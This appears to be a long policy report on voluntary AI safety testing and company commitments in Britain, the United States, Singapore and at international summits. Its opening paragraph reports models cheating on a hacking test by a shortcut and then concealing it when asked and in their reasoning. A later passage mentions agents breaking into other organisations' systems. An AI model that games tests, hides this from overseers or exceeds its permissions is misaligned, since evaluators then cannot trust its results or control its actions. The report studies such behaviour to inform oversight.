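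If a model finds the hidden text by a shortcut, its score overstates the hacking skill it has demonstrated. The models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked, and often did not mention it in their written reasoning. Testers therefore have to monitor what a model does during a task as well as read its answer. This takes time and detailed records, and makes the amount of access testers get under a voluntary agreement more important.

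At the end of November 2026 the institute's directors wrote to the Prime Minister in de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). The institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that no reliable proof exists that they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI appeared to have assisted a cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry the week before. He wants the G20 to reach an agreement in 2027, when Britain chairs the group. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) names permanent human control over AI systems as its core principle.

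### Access that depends on goodwill

UK AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. They also credit it with bringing talented engineers into government on lower salaries than companies pay. But they think its way of working is under threat because it depends on early access to models, which it has no legal power to demand. In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, Taylor (2026) describes the institute's position as delicate, because it needs the companies' goodwill while calls for the government to regulate them are growing.

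The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called the institute's work invaluable but its voluntary basis inadequate. Cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see a new model before release or hear about an incident, and it does not settle what happens when the institute considers a model unsafe and the company disagrees. Developers currently decide which risks the public has to accept, but the committee thought that elected ministers, answerable to Parliament, should make that decision.

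Supporters of the voluntary approach reply that trust and confidentiality have given governments access that no statute has yet secured. The ChatGPT Agent tests support this view, because OpenAI showed British officials unfinished safeguards and the private reasoning of its monitor. A company's lawyers might fight to withhold such material from a regulator that could fine it. Braithwaite and colleagues similarly found in their fieldwork that staff told friendly inspectors far more than they told tough ones.

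The EU's AI Act is the closest legal equivalent. It lets the European Commission request access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, and fine a developer that refuses. But the power to fine is only months old, and the Act allows this access mainly when officials lack information about compliance or suspect a systemic risk. It does not set up routine testing before each launch. Voluntary testing therefore reaches further than the law for now, though largely because the law is so new.

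A statute could also leave most of the cooperation in place. It might protect what testers learn and require developers to provide access, with a penalty only for refusal. The institute could keep its friendly relations with companies that cooperate while another body dealt with those that do not. Jurisdiction is the harder problem for Britain because, as the committee noted, most leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China, beyond the reach of British law. Parliament could still set conditions for selling a model in Britain, but a developer might then launch there late or not at all.

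### From the US AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The American government has jurisdiction over most of the leading developers, and it has also chosen voluntary testing. The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute within NIST, and the institute signed the 2024 agreements. The Trump administration renamed it CAISI in 2025. According to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, the Commerce Department wanted CAISI to evaluate the capabilities of AI systems and identify weaknesses and threats in American and foreign systems. In the same announcement, the department complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

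CAISI became the industry's main contact in the federal government for testing commercial AI. It continued to test models before release and signed agreements with three more developers. Voluntary agreements can therefore survive a change of government, at least when companies and the new officials both find them useful. The parties can also change them without a vote in Congress, as they did when they renegotiated the 2024 agreements.

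### The June 2026 executive order

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave pre-release testing a more formal basis on 2 June 2026. It gave officials 60 days to develop a classified set of tests for advanced hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), in consultation with other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The tests measure the danger directly, unlike a threshold for training compute, but only for cyberattacks. A model that was unusually good at designing pathogens but poor at hacking would not be covered.

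Developers can ask the government whether a model they are building qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other "trusted partners". Officials and the developer choose these partners together, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early. Earlier drafts of the executive order set the period at 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

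The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, although some summaries, including one by the law firm King & Spalding, describe them as coming before public release. The government may therefore have more time in practice before the public gets the model. But 30 days is a maximum, so a company that offered two days would still be within the terms of the order. Two days might be enough to find a jailbreak, but probably not to learn how an agent behaves on long tasks or to check whether it cheated.

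The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or approval before release. The White House also said that it was not overseeing AI models, because doing so would be government overreach with "chilling effects on free speech and innovation" (quoted by King & Spalding). These statements reassure companies, but they also signal that the administration does not plan to escalate to stricter enforcement if companies stop cooperating.

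### Results the public cannot see

About a week after the order, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays the story, describes a fight inside the White House over who reviews powerful models and how much the public sees. The order had given the main technical decision to the NSA and a consulting role to the Department of Commerce, NIST's parent department.

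The White House finished the voluntary framework that summer. The government invites developers to take part in its tests, which check whether a model can carry out cyberattacks, according to The Next Web's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*. Forlini (2026) reported in *Fortune* that officials reviewed a draft with several large technology companies on 4 August but had no plans to publish it. The framework was still secret five weeks later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

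The government has good reason to keep its tests secret. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to do well on them, and an attacker could learn from the methods. But the government could publish the rules of the process without either risk, including how long testers get, which companies take part, and what happens when a model does badly. Unless it does, a bank that wants to use a new model cannot tell whether the government tested it for two days, for a month or not at all.

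CAISI's position grew less secure in the autumn. On 29 September, Trump made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI, as Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. At about the same time, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with the president on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

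In November the Associated Press reported that officials had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. The story also described concerns about the centre's independence (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). ABC News' version, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), reported that the centre was tiny, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Some work with companies still reaches the public. In October Scale AI published DualChem, a test that helps agencies judge the risks of AI in chemistry, through a partnership with the centre (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026).

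Confidentiality is a bigger problem when the tester is not independent. People may still have reason to believe a respected scientific body that vouches for a model without publishing its evidence. They have less reason to believe a tester that political staff can influence and whose results are secret. British testers also work inside a government department, but UK AISI continues to publish findings that embarrass developers, and its directors' warning in November embarrassed ministers too.

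### Bills to make testing a legal duty

Congress could remove the uncertainty about whether companies will grant access by making tests compulsory. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed this in September 2025 in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Congress has not passed. The bill would require developers of the most advanced models to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and supply information on request, including a model's code and weights. They could not deploy a model without complying, and violations would carry a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

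In June 2026, members of both parties released a discussion draft of a federal AI framework. It would temporarily override certain state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury. California and New York have passed laws on frontier models, but Congress has not. If a federal law replaced those states' requirements with voluntary testing, American developers would have fewer obligations.

A milder law could rely on outside evaluators instead of a government programme. It could let developers choose the evaluators, require no licence for them, and allow the government to block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

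An evaluator that depends on a developer's business has a reason to be lenient, but if evaluators needed a licence, the government could revoke it. The standard for blocking a model would also be hard to meet, because testers can show that a model helps people plan cyberattacks but can rarely show that a catastrophe is imminent, and the developer would hold much of the evidence.

A court should arguably be involved, because an administration that could block models on its own authority might use that power against a company it disliked. Reports of White House influence over CAISI give grounds for this concern. A law requiring court approval would also give the government a way to stop a dangerous release, which the voluntary framework does not. A lower standard of proof, such as a substantial risk of serious harm, would make the power easier to use in time while keeping the protection of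 a court.

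## Singapore's testing tools and guidance

Most of Singapore's voluntary programme deals with the products companies make with frontier models, such as a bank's chatbot, while the British and American institutes concentrate on the models themselves. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates telecoms and media and promotes the digital industry, writes guidance, gives away testing software and pairs companies that use AI with companies that test it. IMDA also does some work on frontier models, including a partnership with Microsoft that CNA's *Singapore deepens AI safety push with IMDA-Microsoft partnership* (2026) reported in June.

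### A framework for each generation of AI

IMDA has revised its Model AI Governance Framework as the technology has changed. The original, from 2019 and 2020, is for companies that use AI to make or support decisions. IMDA advises them to make someone responsible for the system, maintain the quality of their data and models, and tell customers how they use AI. IMDA also advises them to consider how likely and how severe a mistake would be when deciding how closely people need to supervise the system. For example, a shop might let software recommend shoes unsupervised, while a clinic would want a doctor to approve a diagnosis.

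The 2024 version for generative AI has nine parts, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *News* page. They cover accountability, data, development and deployment, incident reporting, testing, security, labelling AI-made content, safety research and the public good. Much of this is work for model developers and governments, so a company that only buys a chatbot can do at most part of it.

In January 2026 IMDA published a version of its governance framework for AI agents. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) lists the framework's four parts. A company that wants an agent to pay its suppliers can serve as an example.

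- Assess and limit the risks in advance. The company might let the agent pay only known suppliers, up to a fixed sum.
- Keep people accountable. A named manager approves anything larger.
- Use technical controls. The company tests the agent before launch and logs what it does.
- Help users act responsibly. Staff learn what the agent can do and when to step in.

Companies can ignore this advice, but they remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out. The framework also covers companies that use someone else's agent.

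Companies help write the guidance. IMDA published the generative AI version with the AI Verify Foundation, its non-profit subsidiary, whose members include many technology companies. In May 2026 IMDA added case studies from companies such as PwC, Workday and Tencent to the agentic version. The case studies keep the advice practical but favour what companies already do, because they can only describe precautions that a company has adopted.

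### How a company uses AI Verify

Singapore launched AI Verify as a pilot in May 2022. Companies can use it to check their AI against 11 principles, including transparency, safety and fairness. They can run the tests themselves, so they do not have to show their models to competitors or officials.

A lender, for example, might test a model that predicts which applicants will fail to repay a loan. The lender first chooses a report template, which determines the required tests. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *How It Works*, the lender then supplies the model as a file, along with test data and settings. The toolkit treats the model as a black box, feeding in data and examining the predictions without looking at how the model works inside. The lender also picks a measure of fairness with the help of a decision tree.

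The toolkit then runs three technical tests. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Sample Report* (2023) shows what the results look like for a fictional lender.

| Test | What it measures | Result for the imaginary lender |
|---|---|---|
| Explainability | How much each fact about an applicant contributes to the predictions | Loan amount and income mattered most; gender and race came fourth and fifth of eight |
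| Robustness | Whether accuracy falls when someone alters the data | Accuracy fell from 50% to 26% |
| Fairness | Whether error rates differ between groups | On one measure, the rates for two gender groups differed by 4 percentage points for one predicted outcome and 1 point for the other |

Staff also complete process checks on how the company manages its AI. Each check lists something the company should do and the evidence that would show it does so. For instance, the company should have a policy on what it tells consumers about its AI, and the evidence is the policy document. Staff answer "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and can give reasons. The imaginary lender answered "yes" to 32 of 85 checks, "no" to 29 and "not applicable" to 24.

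The final report combines the test results and the answers with advice, but it gives no overall pass or fail. The lender received a report even though the imaginary model was right only half the time, which may be no better than chance, and the lender had skipped 29 recommended practices. For the explainability result, the advice was to consider telling stakeholders which factors mattered, or to group the factors into vaguer categories if they were sensitive. That part of the report included no warning that it may be wrong for a lender to use race at all.

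Singapore acknowledged these limits from the start. The Ministry of Communications and Information's *Singapore launches worlds first AI testing framework and toolkit to promote transparency* (2022) explained that AI Verify does not define ethical standards or guarantee that a system is safe or unbiased. A "yes" also depends on the company's word unless an outside auditor reads the documents. Customers learn almost nothing about a product's quality from hearing only that it "was tested with AI Verify", though a bank that studies a supplier's full report can learn a good deal.

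IMDA extended the process checks to generative AI in May 2025, and the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* now lists 106 of them. The toolkit's technical tests still cover only traditional models, such as the lender's. The foundation offers a separate toolkit, Project Moonshot, for chatbots and similar products. IMDA has also written a starter kit on testing them for false statements, undesirable content, data leaks and vulnerability to attack.

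### Who shapes the tests

The AI Verify Foundation, which began work in June 2023, had about 200 member organisations two years later. Google, Microsoft, Red Hat and Salesforce were among the first premier members, the top tier. Two-thirds of the premier members' representatives can approve an amendment to the foundation's charter. Large technology companies therefore have influence over a body that designs tests for products like theirs. Some ordinary members sell AI safety products and gain when more companies decide they need testing.

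This conflict of interest does limited damage for now because the tests are voluntary, but it would matter more if governments or large buyers began to require them. Singapore has proposed an international standard for testing generative AI, ISO/IEC 42119-8, which builds on IMDA's tools, according to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*. Like Japan AISI, IMDA has matched its framework to NIST's guidance, in its case for companies that work in both Singapore and the United States. Choices the foundation's members make in Singapore could therefore end up in contracts elsewhere.

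### The Global AI Assurance Pilot

In February 2025 IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation began pairing companies that had built generative AI products with outside firms that could test them. The foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) covers 17 applications and 16 testing firms from Singapore and eight other jurisdictions. Twelve of the applications were for companies' own staff and five were for the public. Most of them summarised documents or answered questions using a company's files, and only three used agents. A person took part in the workflow in 12 of the 17 applications.

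Deciding what to test took so long that little time remained for testing. Companies worried most about inaccurate answers, but accuracy means different things in different products. A standard score for summaries may weight every fact equally, but a colonoscopy summary with the wrong number of polyps could be useless.

Finding suitable test data was the most common difficulty, affecting 13 of the 17 applications. Public benchmarks rarely matched what a product did, so testers had to adapt old records or invent realistic cases. Some testers could not get enough access to the application or to experts who knew what a good answer looked like. Most used a language model to judge the answers, because people could not read them all. The foundation advised companies to check the model's judgments carefully against those of human experts.

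Most testers ran only a few hundred test cases, which is too few to find rare failures. If a product fails at a rate *p*, the chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* independent tests is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If a product fails once in 10,000 uses, 300 tests have about a 3 per cent chance of revealing the problem. By the formula, catching it with 99.99 per cent confidence takes about 92,000 tests, not the roughly 10,000 that Safeer Mohiuddin, a co-founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI, gave in a guest article for the pilot report. Running 10,000 tests would catch it only 63 per cent of the time. Testers can improve their odds by targeting likely weak points, as Mohiuddin recommended, but they have to guess where those are.

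IMDA and the foundation did not ask to see the test results, so IMDA learned how companies test AI but not how often the products failed. Not asking probably made it easier to recruit banks and hospitals, which might not have wanted a government agency to read a list of their products' faults.

### A hospital tests its report summariser

Changi General Hospital, a public hospital in Singapore, had built an application that summarises reports on colonoscopies and tissue samples and recommends follow-up for the patient under American medical guidelines. It hoped to use the application widely without having a person check every summary. The hospital already scored the summaries with a popular open-source tool, but did not know whether it could trust the scores.

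The hospital worked with SoftServe, a software consultancy, which describes the tests in the AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025). Hospital staff prepared about 100 anonymised reports from past patients, and experts supplied the correct answers. The staff changed the application's instructions so that it also listed eight key facts in a fixed format. SoftServe wrote the medical guidelines as ordinary computer code, so that a program could work out the recommendation from a given set of facts.

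The testers then compared the application's facts and recommendations with the experts'. They also looked for contradictions, such as finding no adenomas (growths that can become cancerous) but reporting a size for the largest one. The testers planned a similar check of the experts' answers but did not do it during the pilot.

Sometimes the application got a fact wrong but still made the right recommendation, because different findings can lead to the same follow-up. A test that checked only the recommendation would have passed these cases, even though the same misreading could harm another patient. The testers also found that their test code left out some unusual cases and needed correcting.

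The work took about 30 hours, which is little time for a medical product. But the team thought that 100 reports could not capture the variety of real ones, and suggested that measuring accuracy better might take 1,000. It also concluded that experts had to stay involved after launch, which is hard to reconcile with the hospital's hope of doing without manual checks. Another hospital can copy the method, but it cannot tell how well the application did because the accuracy figures are confidential.

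### Private testers instead of state inspectors

The pilot became a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, in July 2025. The AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* counts 30 tested applications from 14 sectors by May 2026. The foundation's *Case Study Compendium* lists 17 from 2025 and 13 from 2026, so the total probably includes those from the pilot. The newer applications include a hiring agent, a chatbot that gives junior doctors clinical guidance, and another that offers children emotional support.

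Agents are harder to test because they can do damage while reaching a correct result. In October 2026, IMDA released a testing kit for them, after several incidents in which agents had broken into other organisations' systems. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) reports that testers use the kit to check which tools an agent used, what information it saw and whether it stayed within its permissions. IMDA consulted more than 20 companies on the kit, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

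On the same day, the AI Verify Foundation accredited its first five testing firms: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. All five had taken part in the pilot. The foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* requires firms to show technical skill, sound finances and a commitment to do business in Singapore. Accreditation is free and lasts 12 months. It applies to the tester, and the foundation warns that it does not certify any AI system as safe. A test covers only the risks the parties agreed on and the product as it was at the time of testing.

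Private testers could check far more products than a government could. A state institute with about a hundred specialists can examine the main frontier models, but not every chatbot used by a hospital or bank. Companies may also be as frank with a tester they have hired as with a friendly government inspector.

The company being tested chooses the tester, decides what to test and can keep the results to itself, which weakens the scheme. Financial auditors are also tempted to be lenient with the clients who pay them, but the law requires many companies to have an audit and file the result. Singapore has set up accreditation for testers without making the tests compulsory. The foundation could refuse to renew a lenient testing firm's accreditation, but leniency is difficult to detect if the results are confidential. An inspector with legal powers could examine a product even if its owner objected.

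### Uptake and evidence of fewer harms

The available figures indicate interest in testing but don't measure how common it is. Ten companies had tried AI Verify or commented on it by its launch in 2022, and the foundation has since gained about 200 members. Membership is weak evidence of use, since a company can join without testing anything. The 30 case studies are better evidence, and three organisations (Changi General Hospital, the technology company NCS and the software firm Fourtitude) took part in both rounds, so they presumably found the first one useful. But 30 is very few compared with the number of AI products in use in Singapore, and companies that volunteer are probably more careful than average.

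None of these figures shows that testing has reduced harm. The case studies describe methods and lessons, some of which help developers fix faults. To show that testing reduces harm, researchers would have to compare incidents involving tested and untested products. They would need reliable incident reports and a way to account for the greater care taken by developers who volunteer for testing.

A company that relies on a poor test could become overconfident in the safety of its AI system. The World Privacy Forum's *Risky Analysis*, a review of AI governance tools from many countries, found that some of these tools use measurement methods in unsuitable settings.

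### Where Singapore uses binding law

Singapore uses binding law for some harms that spread quickly online. A 2024 amendment to its election laws bans publishing online election advertising that uses realistic AI-made or manipulated content to show a candidate saying or doing something they did not say or do. The ban applies from when an election is formally called until the polls close. Officials can order people and platforms to take the content down, and a social media company that disobeys can be fined up to S$1 million.

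IMDA itself has binding powers over online safety. It can order social media services to block users in Singapore from seeing the worst content, such as material that promotes terrorism or the sexual abuse of children. In November 2025 Parliament passed a law to create an Online Safety Commission, which can order platforms to act on behalf of victims, including people shown in deepfakes.

In these cases officials can see the harmful content and know which platform to order to remove it. It is harder to write an order about whether a company tested its chatbot well enough before launch, and Singapore leaves that testing mostly to voluntary frameworks and private testers. Older laws still apply to the results. A bank can legally ignore the agentic framework, but it must answer to its regulator and its customers if the agent leaks their data or sends their money to the wrong account.

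## Company promises made to governments, and how well they were kept

Governments that do not want to give AI companies orders often ask them for public promises instead. Anyone can read these promises and compare them with what the companies later do, whereas UK AISI and CAISI negotiate their testing agreements with one developer at a time. Since 2023, large AI developers have made public promises to the White House, at a summit in Seoul, through the G7's Hiroshima AI Process and in Paris. Signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is also voluntary, but that code is backed by a statute.

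| Scheme | Who takes part | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | 16 companies | Nobody | No penalty |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, 2024 | 20 companies | Nobody | No penalty |
| Hiroshima reporting framework, 2025 | 25 organisations by May 2026 | Each organisation vouches for its own answers | No penalty |
| Paris Call, 2026 | Nine or ten companies and at least six governments | Nobody so far | No penalty |
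| EU code of practice, 2025 | More than 20 companies at first | The European Commission's AI Office | Fines, if the company has also breached the AI Act |

### Eight promises to the White House

The Biden administration collected the first set of promises. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

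Each company made eight promises. It would share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights, reward outsiders who reported flaws, and have both staff and outsiders attack its models to look for dangers. It would also help people recognise AI-generated audio and images, publish what its models could and could not do, study AI's risks to society, and use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer.

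The July text covered only models more powerful than GPT-4 and every other model then available, so a company that trailed the leaders would have had no obligations until it overtook them. The September text fixed this by covering any model more powerful than the company's own best. The promises were to last until regulation on the same subjects took effect. President Trump later revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody cancelled the promises.

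The White House did not arrange for anyone to monitor the companies' voluntary commitments. Two years later, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) assessed whether the companies had kept them in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

### Scoring the sixteen companies

The researchers, from Brown, Harvard and Stanford, turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, each based on a phrase from the original text. For instance, the companies had promised to empower their trust and safety teams. To earn the point for this, a company had to name such a team and publish evidence that the team had enough resources or the authority to deal with risks.

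Two researchers separately scored every company on every question, making 480 judgements in all. They used only documents that the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76 per cent of the judgements and settled the rest with their co-authors. Much of the disagreement came from the wording of the promises. An official would struggle to hold a company to a promise if two people with the same documents often cannot agree whether the company has kept it.

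The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 points out of 30 (83 per cent), followed by Anthropic (80 per cent), Google (77 per cent) and Microsoft (73 per cent). Apple came last with four points (13 per cent), but it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced AI, took the top six places and averaged 74 per cent, while the other ten companies averaged 41 per cent. The companies that signed in July 2023 also scored much higher than those that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises suited the July signers' businesses better. This is plausible, since a company that mostly builds on other developers' models has less to test and fewer model weights to protect.

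Companies did worst at securing model weights, with an average score of 17 per cent according to the study's abstract. Eleven companies scored zero, and only Anthropic indicated that it had a programme for detecting threats from its own staff. The study's results section gives the average as 22.9 per cent, but that cannot be right given those eleven zeros, because no company earned more than two of the three points. Companies did next worst at rewarding outsiders who report flaws, where the average was 34 per cent and eight companies scored zero.

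Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government, both through their testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. In this case, a specific agreement with a named agency led to sharing that a general promise had not, at least as far as the other 14 companies disclosed.

Some of the high scores mean little. The companies averaged 92 per cent on marking AI-made content, but half of them built no audio or image models and so had nothing to mark. All sixteen earned a point for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, but the researchers found no clear evidence that members shared information about risks there.

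### The Seoul promise to set limits

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies promised to decide in advance when a model would be too dangerous. Twenty companies eventually signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta, and the Chinese developers Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.ai. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), they agreed to assess the risks of their frontier models, set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and explain what they would do if a model reached one. They also agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below the threshold.

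This promise is stronger than any of the eight made to the White House, because keeping it could require a company to give up its best product. But each company sets its own thresholds, runs the tests and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. A company could technically keep the promise by setting a threshold that no model is likely to reach.

The signatories also promised to publish their plans, usually called frontier safety frameworks. By November 2025, eight of the twenty, including all three Chinese companies, had not done so, and they faced no penalty. This is the clearest breach in any of the voluntary schemes, since anyone can check whether a company has published a framework.

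In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve existing frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. They work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for better risk management. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it organises its own oversight. They draw on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

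The median framework scored about 18 per cent in SaferAI's assessment. A company that matched the best of its peers on every point would have scored 54 per cent. Companies could therefore do much better by copying practices their competitors already use, but that alone would still leave out nearly half of what SaferAI looked for.

Stelling and colleagues found many commitments too vague for an outsider to predict what a company would do or to tell afterwards whether it had kept them. For example, a framework might promise "appropriate" safeguards once a model can help with a cyberattack. If the company then released the model with a simple filter, nobody could show that it had broken the promise.

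### What the scores can show

The White House study measured what companies disclosed, and a company may do more than it publishes. A zero meant the researchers found no adequate document. Weight security is the obvious example, because a detailed description of a company's defences would help a thief. The researchers acknowledged this but pointed out that at least one company had disclosed something on each of the three security questions. The others could probably have said more without much risk.

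A company can also earn the point for an impressive policy that its staff ignore. The researchers gave credit for any reasonable step towards a promise, even if the company also did something that worked against it. They gave Meta the point for protecting children because it worked with the child-safety group Thorn, although they noted that encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

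Disclosure is still worth measuring because journalists, customers and employees can hold a company to a policy it has published. And if a company has published nothing about a promise it made to a government two years earlier, the public has no reason to assume it kept the promise.

It is harder to tell whether the promises changed anything. All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, but they would have advertised that anyway. The Seoul commitments were modelled partly on frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), so those companies were promising to do what they already did. The other nine frameworks are better evidence of the summit's effect. Some of the companies that wrote them might have done so anyway, but the summit gave all of them a reason to and a common idea of what a framework should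 contain.

On average, companies published some evidence for 53 per cent of their White House promises. The 18 per cent median for the Seoul frameworks is a grade for the quality of a company's plan, measured against industries with decades of experience in managing disasters. The two figures cannot be compared directly, so the lower one does not show that companies took Seoul less seriously.

### Reporting under the Hiroshima Process

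The Hiroshima AI Process has a code of conduct with 11 actions for developers of advanced AI. Companies do not sign it, but they can answer a standard set of questions about how they follow it. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, publishes the answers. This makes companies easier to compare than they were under the White House scheme, where researchers had to search hundreds of documents for evidence.

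Businesses, academics and civil society groups contributed to the first draft of the questions in the OECD's Hiroshima Process framework, and 20 organisations from 10 countries tested the draft in mid-2024, according to *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process*. The framework opened in February 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Fujitsu, Google, Microsoft, NEC, NTT, OpenAI, Salesforce and SoftBank were among those that pledged to take part in the first round.

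Nobody outside the company verifies its answers to the Hiroshima AI reporting framework. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* requires an organisation to state that its answers are true to the best of its knowledge and to report at least once every 12 months. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* notes that the OECD lists participants but does not regard the listing as an endorsement or certification.

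The OECD's (2025) analysis of the first reports found that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, including attacks on their own systems and AI tools that help explain how a model behaves. It also found that they identified and evaluated risks in very different ways. These findings rely on self-reports, and organisations with little to report did not have to submit one.

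The Hiroshima reporting scheme has hardly grown, gaining at most five organisations in the year or so to May 2026. The OECD counted 20 organisations in its summary of the 2025 analysis, but 25 reports from the same round on its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* page. CAIDP, a research and advocacy group that belongs to the process's circle of partners, put the total at 25 by 4 May 2026 in its *Hiroshima AI Process*.

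Later that month, the OECD launched version 2.0, which is aimed particularly at small and medium-sized companies. This may increase the number of reports, but more reports from small companies will not show how the leading developers manage the most serious risks. The next analysis will cover reports received by 1 September 2026.

The framework could matter more if a government gave it legal weight. Anthropic has asked for Hiroshima reports to count towards the legal reporting duty Japan is planning. If Japan agreed and also penalised false reports, companies would have more to lose from careless or flattering answers.

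### The Paris Call

The newest promises date from 9 November 2026, when President Macron hosted a meeting at the Élysée Palace that about 50 people joined by video. Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Hugging Face were among the companies that signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury Secretary took part in the discussion.

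Governments have published different lists of who signed the Paris declaration on AI safety and security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six countries and ten companies. The Dutch copy, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), adds Japan, the United Kingdom and Sierra Leone but leaves out the Japanese company Sakana AI. According to the Canadian page, the declaration is open to new endorsements and the list is being updated, which probably explains the extra countries. It does not explain why Sakana AI is missing from the Dutch list.

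Developers made three promises in Paris that go further than earlier ones or state them more firmly. They promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limits and known risks; to build ways to shut a model down, including during training or internal use; and to work towards a governance structure with independent oversight. They also agreed to support tests by independent evaluators, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", so a developer can refuse a test it considers inappropriate.

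The governments promised secure channels for whistleblowers. Together with the companies, they agreed to publish their non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and to create a public collection of testing methods. They also committed to share information and give early warning about serious incidents, but agreed only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

The signatories also promised to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. The EU has legal duties for frontier developers, so in France or the Netherlands the promise mostly repeats the law. Britain has no such duties and Japan has only proposed them, so companies there have little to comply with for now.

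The French safety group CeSIA complained that the Paris Call was too weak. It contains no deadlines, no common limit on risk and no way to check whether anyone has kept their promises. Researchers could do the checking, as they did for the White House promises, but they would again have to decide what some of the words mean. The promise to build shutdown mechanisms is specific enough to test, if a developer lets an evaluator observe a trial shutdown.

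### A voluntary code with a law behind it

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also began as a set of promises that companies helped to write. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, with input from more than 1,000 participants, including AI developers, copyright holders and civil society groups. The code came out in July 2025, two months after the deadline in the AI Act.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters are for all developers of general-purpose models, while the safety and security chapter is only for developers of models that pose systemic risk. These developers write a framework for assessing and reducing severe risks and send the AI Office a report on each model. The Seoul signatories had promised something similar, but they did not have to send it to anyone.

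Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the first to sign. Meta refused, citing legal uncertainty and measures that went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The first list of signatories included none of the large Chinese developers.

Meta's refusal did not exempt it from the Act, so it would have had to work out and defend its own way of complying. Signatories can cite the code, which the Commission said would give them less paperwork and more legal certainty. The Commission also promised to treat signatories as acting in good faith if they had not carried out everything in the code during the first year. The Act also requires it to consider a company's commitments under a code when setting a fine.

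The benefits of signing the EU code come from the law. Companies that signed the White House commitments gained some good publicity, and those that declined lost very little. But a company that declines the EU code takes on extra work and may face more questions, which gives even a reluctant company a reason to sign. This may help explain why most leading Western developers did.

### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

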